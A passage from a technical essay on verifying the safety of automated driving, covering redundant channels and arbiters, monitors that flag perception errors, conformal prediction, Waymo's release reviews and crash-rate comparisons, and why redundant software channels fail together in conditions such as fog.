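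An older line of work does without the simple checker. In the Safety Shell, two or more complete driving systems each build a world model and plan a path, and a program called the arbiter checks every path against every world model. If the current path looks dangerous, the arbiter can hand control to another driving system that can continue the journey, with emergency braking as the last resort.

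The arbiter also waits before switching channels, calculating how long the car can stay on its present path before emergency braking is the only way to avoid the danger. In one simulation, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road, while the second channel placed him correctly. With 1.6 s left, the arbiter kept the preferred channel in case the second one was wrong. The conflict remained a tenth of a second later, and the arbiter switched to the second channel without emergency braking.

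Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with simplified versions of rival designs at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. The table shows results from the tests in which channels missed a pedestrian or a vehicle, and from a test with a ghost pedestrian in the lane. "Completed" is the share of runs in which the car reached its goal in reasonable time.

| Design | One channel misses: collisions / completed | Two channels miss: collisions / completed | Peak braking for a ghost |
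|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no checker | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | not tested |
| One safety world model | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Shared free space | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 0.6 m/s² |
| Two safety world models with RSS | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 0.2 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0.2 m/s² |

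In these tests, collisions depended only on whether some world model still contained the object, not on the arbiter. When both channels missed the object, a two-channel Safety Shell crashed as often as a car with no checker. The Safety Shell did improve availability, because its second full planner could drive around an obstacle where the simpler designs could only stop.

The third channel was right because the experimenters left it undisturbed, so the zeros in its row don't measure how often a real third channel would be right. The undisturbed world models also predicted all movements correctly for three seconds ahead, which makes every design in the table look better than it is. Hanselaar and colleagues write that extending their conclusions to all driving "would be a fallacy", and they know of no method for measuring how different two channels are.

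Fu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Hanselaar's, looked for such differences in real driving software. They tested Baidu's Apollo, the open-source Autoware.Auto and the driver-assistance program openpilot at the same simulated junction in good weather. Ten scenarios had different patterns of random traffic, and one had a single car turning left ahead. The team lacked the computing power to run all three programs at once, so they ran them one after another while a script drove the car identically each time.

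They found 42 wrong outputs, of which 23 were missed objects: 2 by Apollo, 4 by Autoware and 17 by openpilot. Apollo was the most capable, but in one run it detected a crossing cyclist only after he had passed the car's route. Autoware had tracked him since he reached the junction. Apollo also wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cross the car's path, and it overestimated the size of a vehicle ahead, which Autoware measured correctly.

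The comparison is uneven, since openpilot was built for motorways and this version of Autoware for parking. But it does show that a weaker system can be right when the best one is wrong. Fu and colleagues propose an architecture called Daruma to exploit this by continually choosing the channel least likely to be wrong. They didn't test Daruma, and choosing is hard because Autoware was right about the cyclist but reported a ghost object elsewhere, and Daruma would have to tell the two cases apart while driving.

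### The price of a veto

A disagreement between two channels shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. In a road test, the driver can find out by looking out of the window. A car without a driver can't make that check, so designers usually have it act on the more alarming report, which makes it react unnecessarily to false detections.

Whether letting a checker overrule the planner makes a car safer depends on how often the planner misses a real danger compared with how often the checker raises a false alarm. In a hypothetical car, the planner overlooks an obstacle once in 100,000 km. The checker catches nearly all of these misses but also brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle once in 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km it brakes hard about 101 times, and only one of those is necessary. If one in a hundred unnecessary hard brakings ends in a rear-end collision, the checker causes about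 as many collisions as it prevents, although the ones it causes may be less severe. With a tenth as many false alarms, it causes one collision for every ten it prevents. A checker that can overrule the planner therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, and that rate has to be even lower if the planner is better.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Törngren and colleagues give a tunnel and the left lane of a motorway as examples, and Hanselaar and colleagues add a railway crossing. A fallback for such places has to change lanes or drive on to a safe spot, so it needs good perception and planning of its own, which makes it too complex for engineers to verify completely.

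BMW's Personal Pilot L3 avoided some false alarms by requiring two of its three checks to fail before it switched to the fallback, but it could also ignore a correct warning if only one check failed. In a more recent production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end learned model drives while a classical system runs in parallel as a safeguard, according to Nvidia, which supplies the driving software. The CLA's system is Level 2, so the driver remains responsible for catching what both miss.

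Researchers have also begun to measure the drawbacks of letting a checker overrule a planner more directly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a Simplex design with five alternatives in simulated traffic, with 108 runs each, and records how often each rejects a sound plan or resorts to its fallback. It also records whether the car can still complete its trip, since a checker can approve a series of safe manoeuvres that leave the car unable to reach a required checkpoint.

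## The view that components should report their own doubt

When two channels disagree, the car still has to work out which one is wrong. That would be easier if each component estimated how reliable its output was. Suppose the camera software in the fog had reported an empty road but warned that it could not detect people beyond 12 m. The car could have slowed to about 34 km/h, the highest speed from which it can stop within 12 m, or given more weight to a radar.

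Such a warning would not require anyone to have anticipated grey coats in fog, and it would cost far less than a second perception system. It is useful only if it comes when the output is wrong and rarely otherwise.

### Confidence scores and ensembles

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match the share of its reports that are correct, so that 80% of the objects it scores at 0.8 are real. Training does not ensure calibration, but engineers can correct the scores afterwards using labelled images. A calibrated score helps with doubtful detections, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van, but not when the detector misses the pedestrian entirely, because then there is no score.

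An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same job, and engineers treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes a version that takes fewer resources, called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with different neurons switched off at random. If 10 runs out of 100 deviate, engineers may put the certainty at 90%. Ensembles are good at revealing cases the training data didn't cover, because the networks tend to respond to those cases differently. But when networks are trained on the same images, a gap in those images can also make them all miss the same pedestrian.

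### Unfamiliar inputs and changes over time

Other monitors compare the detector's input with the training data, without using the detector's answer. Engineers call an input unlike that data out-of-distribution. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the example of a heavy metal object in the lane that a detector mistakes for trash.

One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this only for images like those in training, so it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. Cheng and colleagues describe another monitor, which stores the patterns of active and inactive neurons that occur during training and rejects any answer with a new pattern. Both monitors measure unfamiliarity rather than error, so they may flag a detector that correctly recognises a new model of car but fail to flag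 one that misses a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene.

Monitors can also detect changes that make no physical sense. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg for about four seconds, and a program that counted the changes could have raised an alarm well before the crash.

Predictions are easier to monitor than detections, because the car can soon compare them with where the other road user went. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) monitors the sequence of prediction errors for a lasting change. A stricter limit on false alarms makes detecting the change take longer.

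### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Engineers set aside *n* labelled examples that the network did not train on, measure the network's error on each, and sort the errors by size. They then take the error at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the tolerated share of failures and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 m and the network places a pedestrian 20 m away, the range runs from 18.8 to 21.2 m. The guarantee is

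P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

It holds because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The argument works for any network, as long as the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the boxes that a detector draws around objects in three sets of driving images. Each of a box's four coordinates was allowed a 10% chance of falling outside its predicted range. The chance that at least one would do so could therefore be as high as 40%, so the guarantee for the whole box was only 60%. The true box lay inside the predicted range in 69% to 75% of cases.

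These percentages are far too low for a safety argument. Engineers can choose a higher percentage, but the ranges then get wider and the calibration set must be larger. To guarantee at most one failure in 10,000 for a single value, they need at least 9,999 calibration examples, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 2% of encounters happen in fog, a method can meet a 90% target even if its predicted range contains the true value in 91% of clear encounters and only 50% of foggy ones.

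A bigger problem is that conditions can shift after calibration. If the examples came from clear days and the car now drives in fog, the new error is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reduces the resulting loss of coverage but gives vaguer answers. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested changing mixtures of 26 data domains. The standard method missed its coverage target for some mixtures, while a correction for the worst case met the target every time but was severely over-cautious.

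A shift can also increase coverage. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), ranges calibrated on traffic slower than 5 m/s contained the true path in 89.7% of cases in slow traffic and 99.8% in faster traffic. The paper attributes the increase to the straighter paths of fast vehicles, which are easier to predict. A shift from easy to difficult traffic would presumably reduce coverage.

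Ries and colleagues also tested a detector on a dataset it had not trained on, and coverage hardly fell. But they appear to have recalibrated the ranges with labelled images from the new dataset, which a manufacturer can't do for conditions it has not yet encountered. And like a confidence score, a range is given only for an object that the detector has reported.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector errs in one of 1,000 encounters. A monitor catches 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm in 1% of the encounters that the detector handles correctly. In a million encounters, the results are:

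| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector wrong** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| **Detector right** | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Undetected errors fall twentyfold, from 1,000 to 50 per million encounters. Of the 10,940 alarms, only 950 are real, or about 9%. Although the monitor is usually right, most of its alarms are false because the detector so rarely errs. Improving the detector lowers the share of real alarms further. If it errs in only one of 10,000 encounters, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

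Current monitors for missed objects are much weaker than this invented one. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) compared several of them on a lidar detector using 6,019 frames from the driving dataset nuScenes. In 15% of the frames, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead or placed it more than 3 m from its true position. The table gives the probability that a monitor rates a random frame with a miss as more suspect than a random frame without one. Guessing would score 0.5.

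| What the monitor uses | Score |
|---|---|
| The detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 |
| Distance from the most similar error-free training frames | 0.617 |
| Activity inside the detector, one frame | 0.686 |
| Activity inside the detector, four frames | 0.704 |

The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with misses. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because these frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to have a high score. Their monitor summarises the activity of the detector's early layers and tracks it over four frames. It can predict a miss 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it can detect a current one, although this may be partly because some misses persist.

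When the best monitor was set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the good frames. About 18% of its alarms were real, hardly more than if frames had been picked at random. If only one frame in 1,000 contained a miss, the same monitor would raise about 800 false alarms for each real one. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a low-overhead additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

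### A road worker in the simulator

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, is an early and unusually open test of such a monitor. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and if it doesn't, SMIRK does not brake. The simulated world is a country road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

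So SMIRK does not brake when a detection is in doubt. This is defensible at Level 1, where the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can hardly counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. Without the autoencoder, the detector also produced too many false positives to meet the team's requirement.

On 158,066 test images with objects up to 80 m away, the autoencoder reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Within 50 m, the miss rate rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the team's limit of 7%. In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but hit the pedestrian in two, both of which began with the pedestrian no more than 20 m ahead. It never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in the other 13 scenarios.

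The results by pedestrian type are more worrying. More than 90% of the additional misses across all distances involved the only man in the test images. He was a road worker, and the training images had included no road workers. The autoencoder correctly flagged him as unfamiliar, so the system rejected him as it would a traffic cone. SMIRK also never re-evaluates an object it has rejected.

### From a warning to a manoeuvre

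If nobody is watching the road, the car itself has to become more cautious when a component reports doubt. The mildest response is to rely more on another sensor. Cheng and colleagues describe fusion that weights each source by the inverse of its error. If the camera measures the distance to a pedestrian as 40 m with an error variance of 4 m², and the radar measures it as 36 m with a variance of 1 m², the weighted average is 36.8 m. If the camera's variance rises to 36 m² in fog, the average moves to 36.1 m, and the camera has almost no influence. The car keeps driving normally, so a false alarm does little harm.

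The next response is to drive more slowly and keep a greater distance. This works even when the location of the danger is unknown, as it is with a monitor like *TRIM*, which indicates that something is missing but not what or where. Slowing down is also reasonable when the alarm is probably false, as long as the car does not brake hard.

At Level 3, the car can request that the driver take over. If the driver needs ten seconds to do so, a car at 60 km/h will travel 167 m first, so a request can help when fog is gradually thickening but not when the detector has just missed someone 30 m ahead. If the driver does not respond, or there is no driver, the last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops in its lane or, better, at the side of the road.

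*Connected Dependability Cage* arranges its responses in a similar order, but without a driver to take over. The mildest response is to exclude a deviating perception model by vote. If the scene is unfamiliar, the car switches to its fallback perception and either continues under restrictions, such as a lower top speed, or stops. A remote operator can change the driving mode, stop the car or steer it.

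The team tested the two monitors behind this design on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. One monitor compared the objects reported by a camera model and a lidar model. It ignored disagreements outside a zone around the car that grows with the car's speed. A box with a picture of a car on it stood in the way. The camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model recognised no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop when the box entered the zone.

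In the other scene, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor, which checks for unfamiliar scenes, raised an alarm because the training data contained nobody in that position, and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception model with recordings of the scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

These are two staged scenes with no count of false or missed alarms. The team tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to perception without AI, the most original part of the design. In both scenes, the car went straight to the most drastic response, an emergency stop. If 9% of its alarms were real, a car that did this in traffic would make about ten unnecessary emergency stops for each necessary one.

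### Confident errors

The main objection to this approach is that a component can be wrong and still report high confidence, which gives no warning of the error. A detector that takes a grey coat for part of the road may report as much confidence as it does when the road is empty. The component would have to detect its mistake using the same data and training that led to it.

Defenders reply that a monitor can base its warning on the activity inside the network rather than on the detector's answer, as Yatbaz and colleagues do, and find at least some misses that the confidence scores do not reveal. It can also compare two models, as the first monitor in the car park did. That often works, but it brings back the cost of a second channel, and both models may still make the same mistake with high confidence.

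I find the most convincing reply in monitoring the conditions instead of the answer.

A car that measures visibility can work out that its camera would not detect a pedestrian beyond 12 m, whether or not one is there. Patel and colleagues describe a study that applies this principle to positioning, in which the car recognises how far it can see in fog and adjusts the filter that estimates its location. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in templates for safety arguments written for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, likewise include a separate guard for the environment, alongside guards for the system's health and its behaviour. Designers must identify fog as a problem before they can build such a guard, but they don't need to identify every kind of coat that fog can hide. The guard does not catch errors that a component makes confidently on a clear day.

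Confident errors can also make the monitor less effective than the base-rate example assumes. Its 95% detection rate comes from errors that engineers already have in their test data. Suppose half the errors on the road arise in conditions missing from that data, and the monitor catches only 20% of those and 95% of the rest. The engineers would still measure 95% in their tests, but on the road the monitor would catch 57.5% of all errors and miss about 43 in 100,000 encounters instead of 5.

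## The view that the whole system should be judged by its driving

Votes, checkers and monitors are all used to detect errors inside the car. But a component error hurts nobody until the vehicle acts on it, and most errors never affect how the vehicle drives. For example, a car that mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry drives past it in the same way. It may therefore make more sense to judge the vehicle by how it drives and leave its developers to assess the parts.

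A component with a better score can even make a car more dangerous. Suppose one detector misses one object in 100, and everything it misses is a car parked on the other side of the road. Another misses one in 1,000, but everything it misses is a pedestrian in the car's lane. The second detector has the better score, but a car that uses it is more dangerous. Tests of the whole vehicle would reveal this. They can also reveal bad interactions between parts, like the one that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander, if they include the situation in which the interaction occurs.

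### Driving models without separate components

Some cars may not have separate components to judge. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Engineers train it to imitate recorded human driving, or let it practise and reward good results. Neither method requires them to teach it what a pedestrian is, so it may have no output that reports one. Without that output, engineers can't count missed detections or write a requirement for them.

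Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel set out the case for end-to-end models in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). In a chain of separate modules, errors pass forward and accumulate. Training the whole network for driving instead adapts its internal representation of the road to what driving requires. However, engineers can no longer easily trace a mistake to its origin. In Tempe, investigators could see that the software kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg, but with a pure end-to-end model they might have found only that the car did not brake.

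One compromise is to keep separate modules for tasks such as perception and prediction but train them together to plan well. Another is to add an independent check, like the classical system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, so that the car keeps at least one part that engineers can specify in the usual way.

### How far a car has to drive

The formula from ISO's false-braking example also works for fatal crashes. If they happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, testers set this to 5%:

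e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this formula to deaths in a report for RAND, an American research institute. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

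The testers need to drive farther if their plan allows for deaths, about 435 million miles for one death and about 578 million for two.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a stated margin can take far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates: 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye). It criticises all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Even so, the expected deaths show why a 20% improvement takes so many miles to demonstrate. At the human rate, about 55 people would die in 5 billion miles, compared with about 44 if the car were 20% safer, and chance alone can easily move either number by seven.

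Less severe harm is easier to measure. RAND gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board to track minor collisions. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, found this was enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often such collisions occur.

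Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety by field testing alone the "approval trap". They propose avoiding it by learning about the components, as a later section discusses, while Waymo took a different approach.

### Releasing a car before its record exists

A developer's first driverless car has no record of driving without a human driver, so the developer has to rely on a prediction when releasing it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how Waymo makes that prediction. Reviewers assess each new release against twelve criteria.

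| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses an attacker could use and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by other road users, compared with a reference driver |
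| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could injure people badly, and how quickly new ones turn up |
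| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, graded by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Missing or weak requirements and progress in resolving them |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service |

Six of the twelve, from collision avoidance testing to the high-severity assessment, concern only how the vehicle behaves. The reference driver in collision avoidance testing is a computer model of a person who is sober and already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist. The predicted collision rate includes simulated crashes as well as real ones. For instance, engineers can simulate how a near miss might have ended.

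Simulation can repeat a rare conflict thousands of times, but only with the kinds of fog and pedestrians that somebody has modelled. Test tracks use real sensors and brakes but cover far fewer situations. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that consumer test protocols exist only for some driver-assistance and active-safety systems, at Levels 0 to 2.

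At Waymo, a committee weighs the twelve results and a safety board decides. The reviewers do not add the results into one number, because Favarò and colleagues consider a complete numerical total impossible at present. The board can also limit the total mileage, divide it among cities, exclude conditions such as denser fog and introduce the release gradually. These limits reduce the number of people exposed before Waymo finds out that the prediction was wrong, if it was.

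Waymo publishes its criteria but not all of its numerical targets, so outsiders can see what the reviewers look at but not how good a result has to be. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide when a car is ready.

### The crash record

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without anyone behind the wheel. It uses police reports and mileage from the areas where the cars operate. Of the eleven crash types it examines, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction.

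Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The expected numbers in the table are the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals are derived from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from the counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
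|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The intervals are narrow enough to rule out luck as the explanation, but they do not account for errors in the data, such as a serious crash for which Waymo could not obtain the police report.

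Waymo produced these figures itself, so an outside check is valuable. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its researchers examined 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Counting only such crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than people. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

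The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

The full study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure suggests that Waymo did not achieve its low rate of missed dangers through frequent unnecessary braking.

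None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise, then its competitor, with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise had significantly more. Most other companies can't be judged this way because they have to report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company that reports crashes, but it can't determine which of them crash more often.

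### What an update does to the record

Waymo's total is now almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Reaching that distance would not be enough to pass their test, because the test also requires no deaths and assumes that the car does not change. Waymo considers its mileage too small to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

The miles were also driven on a series of different software releases. An update that corrects one mistake can cause another, and with a learned model engineers can't confine the change to a few lines of code. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite research showing that training can produce different results even from the same data. Strictly, only the miles driven since the last update count as evidence for the current version.

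Waymo pools data from different software releases in most of its research, because dividing the miles would leave too few in each group. Researchers have often pooled manufacturers for the same reason when studying the effect of emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating what Waymo's service has done for road safety so far, but not for judging whether a week-old release is safe.

A large fleet can quickly drive the miles needed to answer part of the second question. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so its cars drove about 100 million miles in the next six months, or 3.9 million a week. The table applies the 3/r formula at that pace.

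| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | under 4 weeks |
| Death (national rate) | 0.011 | 275 million | 16 months |

If a new release were as good as Waymo's average so far, it would have about an 85% chance of completing the 14 million miles without a serious injury. The company could then show within a month that the release was no worse than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries. To show the same for deaths, it would have to leave the software unchanged for more than a year. Introducing a release gradually also slows the test, because problems take longer to appear when fewer cars run the new software.

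### Counting earlier evidence

The 3/r formula leaves out what engineers already know about a release from simulation and earlier releases. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the new miles, but it normally requires a probability for every possible crash rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues developed, asks for much less. In a simple version, the assessor states only a probability θ (theta) that the car's rate is no higher than a low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable possibilities that fit this statement. If the car is good, its rate is exactly ε. If it isn't, its rate is just above the limit r, which gives an unacceptable car the best chance of getting through the test unnoticed. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate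 is no higher than r is at least

c = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn)]

Solving for the distance gives

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (r − ε)

If r is the human death rate, ε is a tenth of it and c is 95%, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is ten times safer than people needs about 76 million miles without a death. One who is 80% sure needs 159 million, and one who is 50% sure needs 300 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. The comparison is rough because the two calculations define confidence differently, but weak earlier evidence clearly doesn't reduce the number of miles needed.

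The method can also carry some of the evidence for an old release over to an updated one. Suppose the assessor was 90% sure of the old release and is 95% sure that the update did not raise its crash rate. She can then be at least 85% sure of the new release, because the chance that she is wrong about either is at most 15%. That lower confidence raises the distance from 76 to 123 million miles.

The result depends on the evidence for the 90%, which is a strong claim about deaths. A record of minor collisions supports that claim only if the car avoids severe crashes as well as it avoids minor ones. The formula also assumes that the crash rate stays constant, so evidence from city streets provides little support for a release that drives on motorways.

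### Which drivers to compare with

Waymo compares its cars with the average for everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car can beat that average and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo replies that the average shows how its cars affect current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It uses the reference driver in its release tests but can't calculate a crash rate for that driver.

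Human drivers also have older cars on average, which a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly accounted for. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

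Other seemingly minor choices can badly distort the comparison. According to Waymo's page, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who compares Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate makes Waymo's cars look nearly twice as bad as they are. Waymo also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large.

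The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two limits of the IIHS study. The driverless cars did not use motorways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, so the figures apply only to other roads. The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. This matters less for Waymo's comparison, because it counts injuries to anyone in the crash. Airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is on board, show the same 82% reduction.

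### What an average can hide

Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 99 in clear weather and one in fog. Over the same distance in the same conditions, a driverless car has ten in clear weather and ten in fog. Its overall rate is 80% lower, but it has ten times as many injury crashes in fog. If a simple speed limit in fog would prevent most of those fog crashes, the low overall rate does not justify leaving it out.

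Breaking the figures down by crash type and city helps, but the groups soon become too small. Waymo's cars were involved in seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, far too few to show how the cars respond to people in grey coats in fog. No one knows how often human drivers encounter such people, either. The average also doesn't show causes, so engineers still have to study individual events, including those behind the recalls described in a later section.

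Defenders of early release answer that waiting also harms people. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But the model assumes that the cars are already safer, which a developer has to establish before release. Its result also doesn't justify leaving in a danger that the developer could have removed.

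Favarò and colleagues favor judging a system by both averages and single events, as Waymo does. A car has to compare well with human drivers, follow traffic rules and handle particular conflicts. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked an entire release or restricted a service already in operation.

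## Do different channels fail together?

A driving record counts every crash, whether one channel failed or all of them did, but votes, checkers and second world models are worth adding only if one channel is usually right when another is wrong. In the 3cp² bound for a two-out-of-three vote, c is how many times more often than by chance two channels may err together. The vote saves testing only if c is small.

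The car itself can't measure c. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that comparing channels reveals only the weaknesses that the channels don't share. If the camera and the radar both miss a pedestrian, both show an empty road, and a monitor that compares them raises no alarm.

Engineers took the idea of redundancy from hardware, where it works well against wear. When one pump wears out, its spare is no more likely to wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the same benefit does not automatically follow for software, whose failures come from its design. Two channels that drive into the same fog are closer to the software case, because the fog can affect both at once.

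### Easy and difficult encounters

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, explained why programs written by separate teams can fail together even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. For a car, let d(x) be the probability that a channel fails in encounter x. Two channels developed separately in the same way then both fail in that encounter with probability d(x)². Averaging over all encounters gives

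P(both fail) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

where E[d] is the mean failure probability and Var(d) is its variance across encounters. Multiplying the two channels' average failure rates gives only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every encounter is equally difficult. Channels that fail independently in each single encounter therefore still fail together too often over the whole range of encounters.

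In the following invented example, fog makes up 1% of encounters, and the two channels fail independently once the weather is given.

| Weather | Share of encounters | One channel fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Fog | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All encounters | 100% | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

An engineer who knew only the average of 0.0011 would square it and expect a joint failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The true rate is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 80 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from fog. In ISO 21448 terms, fog is a triggering condition that acts as a common cause. Neither channel influences the other, and both may have met their targets in testing.

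The second channel is still useful. It reduces the number of pedestrians the car misses by a factor of about 11, but the engineer expected a factor of about 900. With three such channels and a two-out-of-three vote, the car would miss fewer pedestrians than with one channel by a factor of about 4, whereas the multiplication gives about 300.

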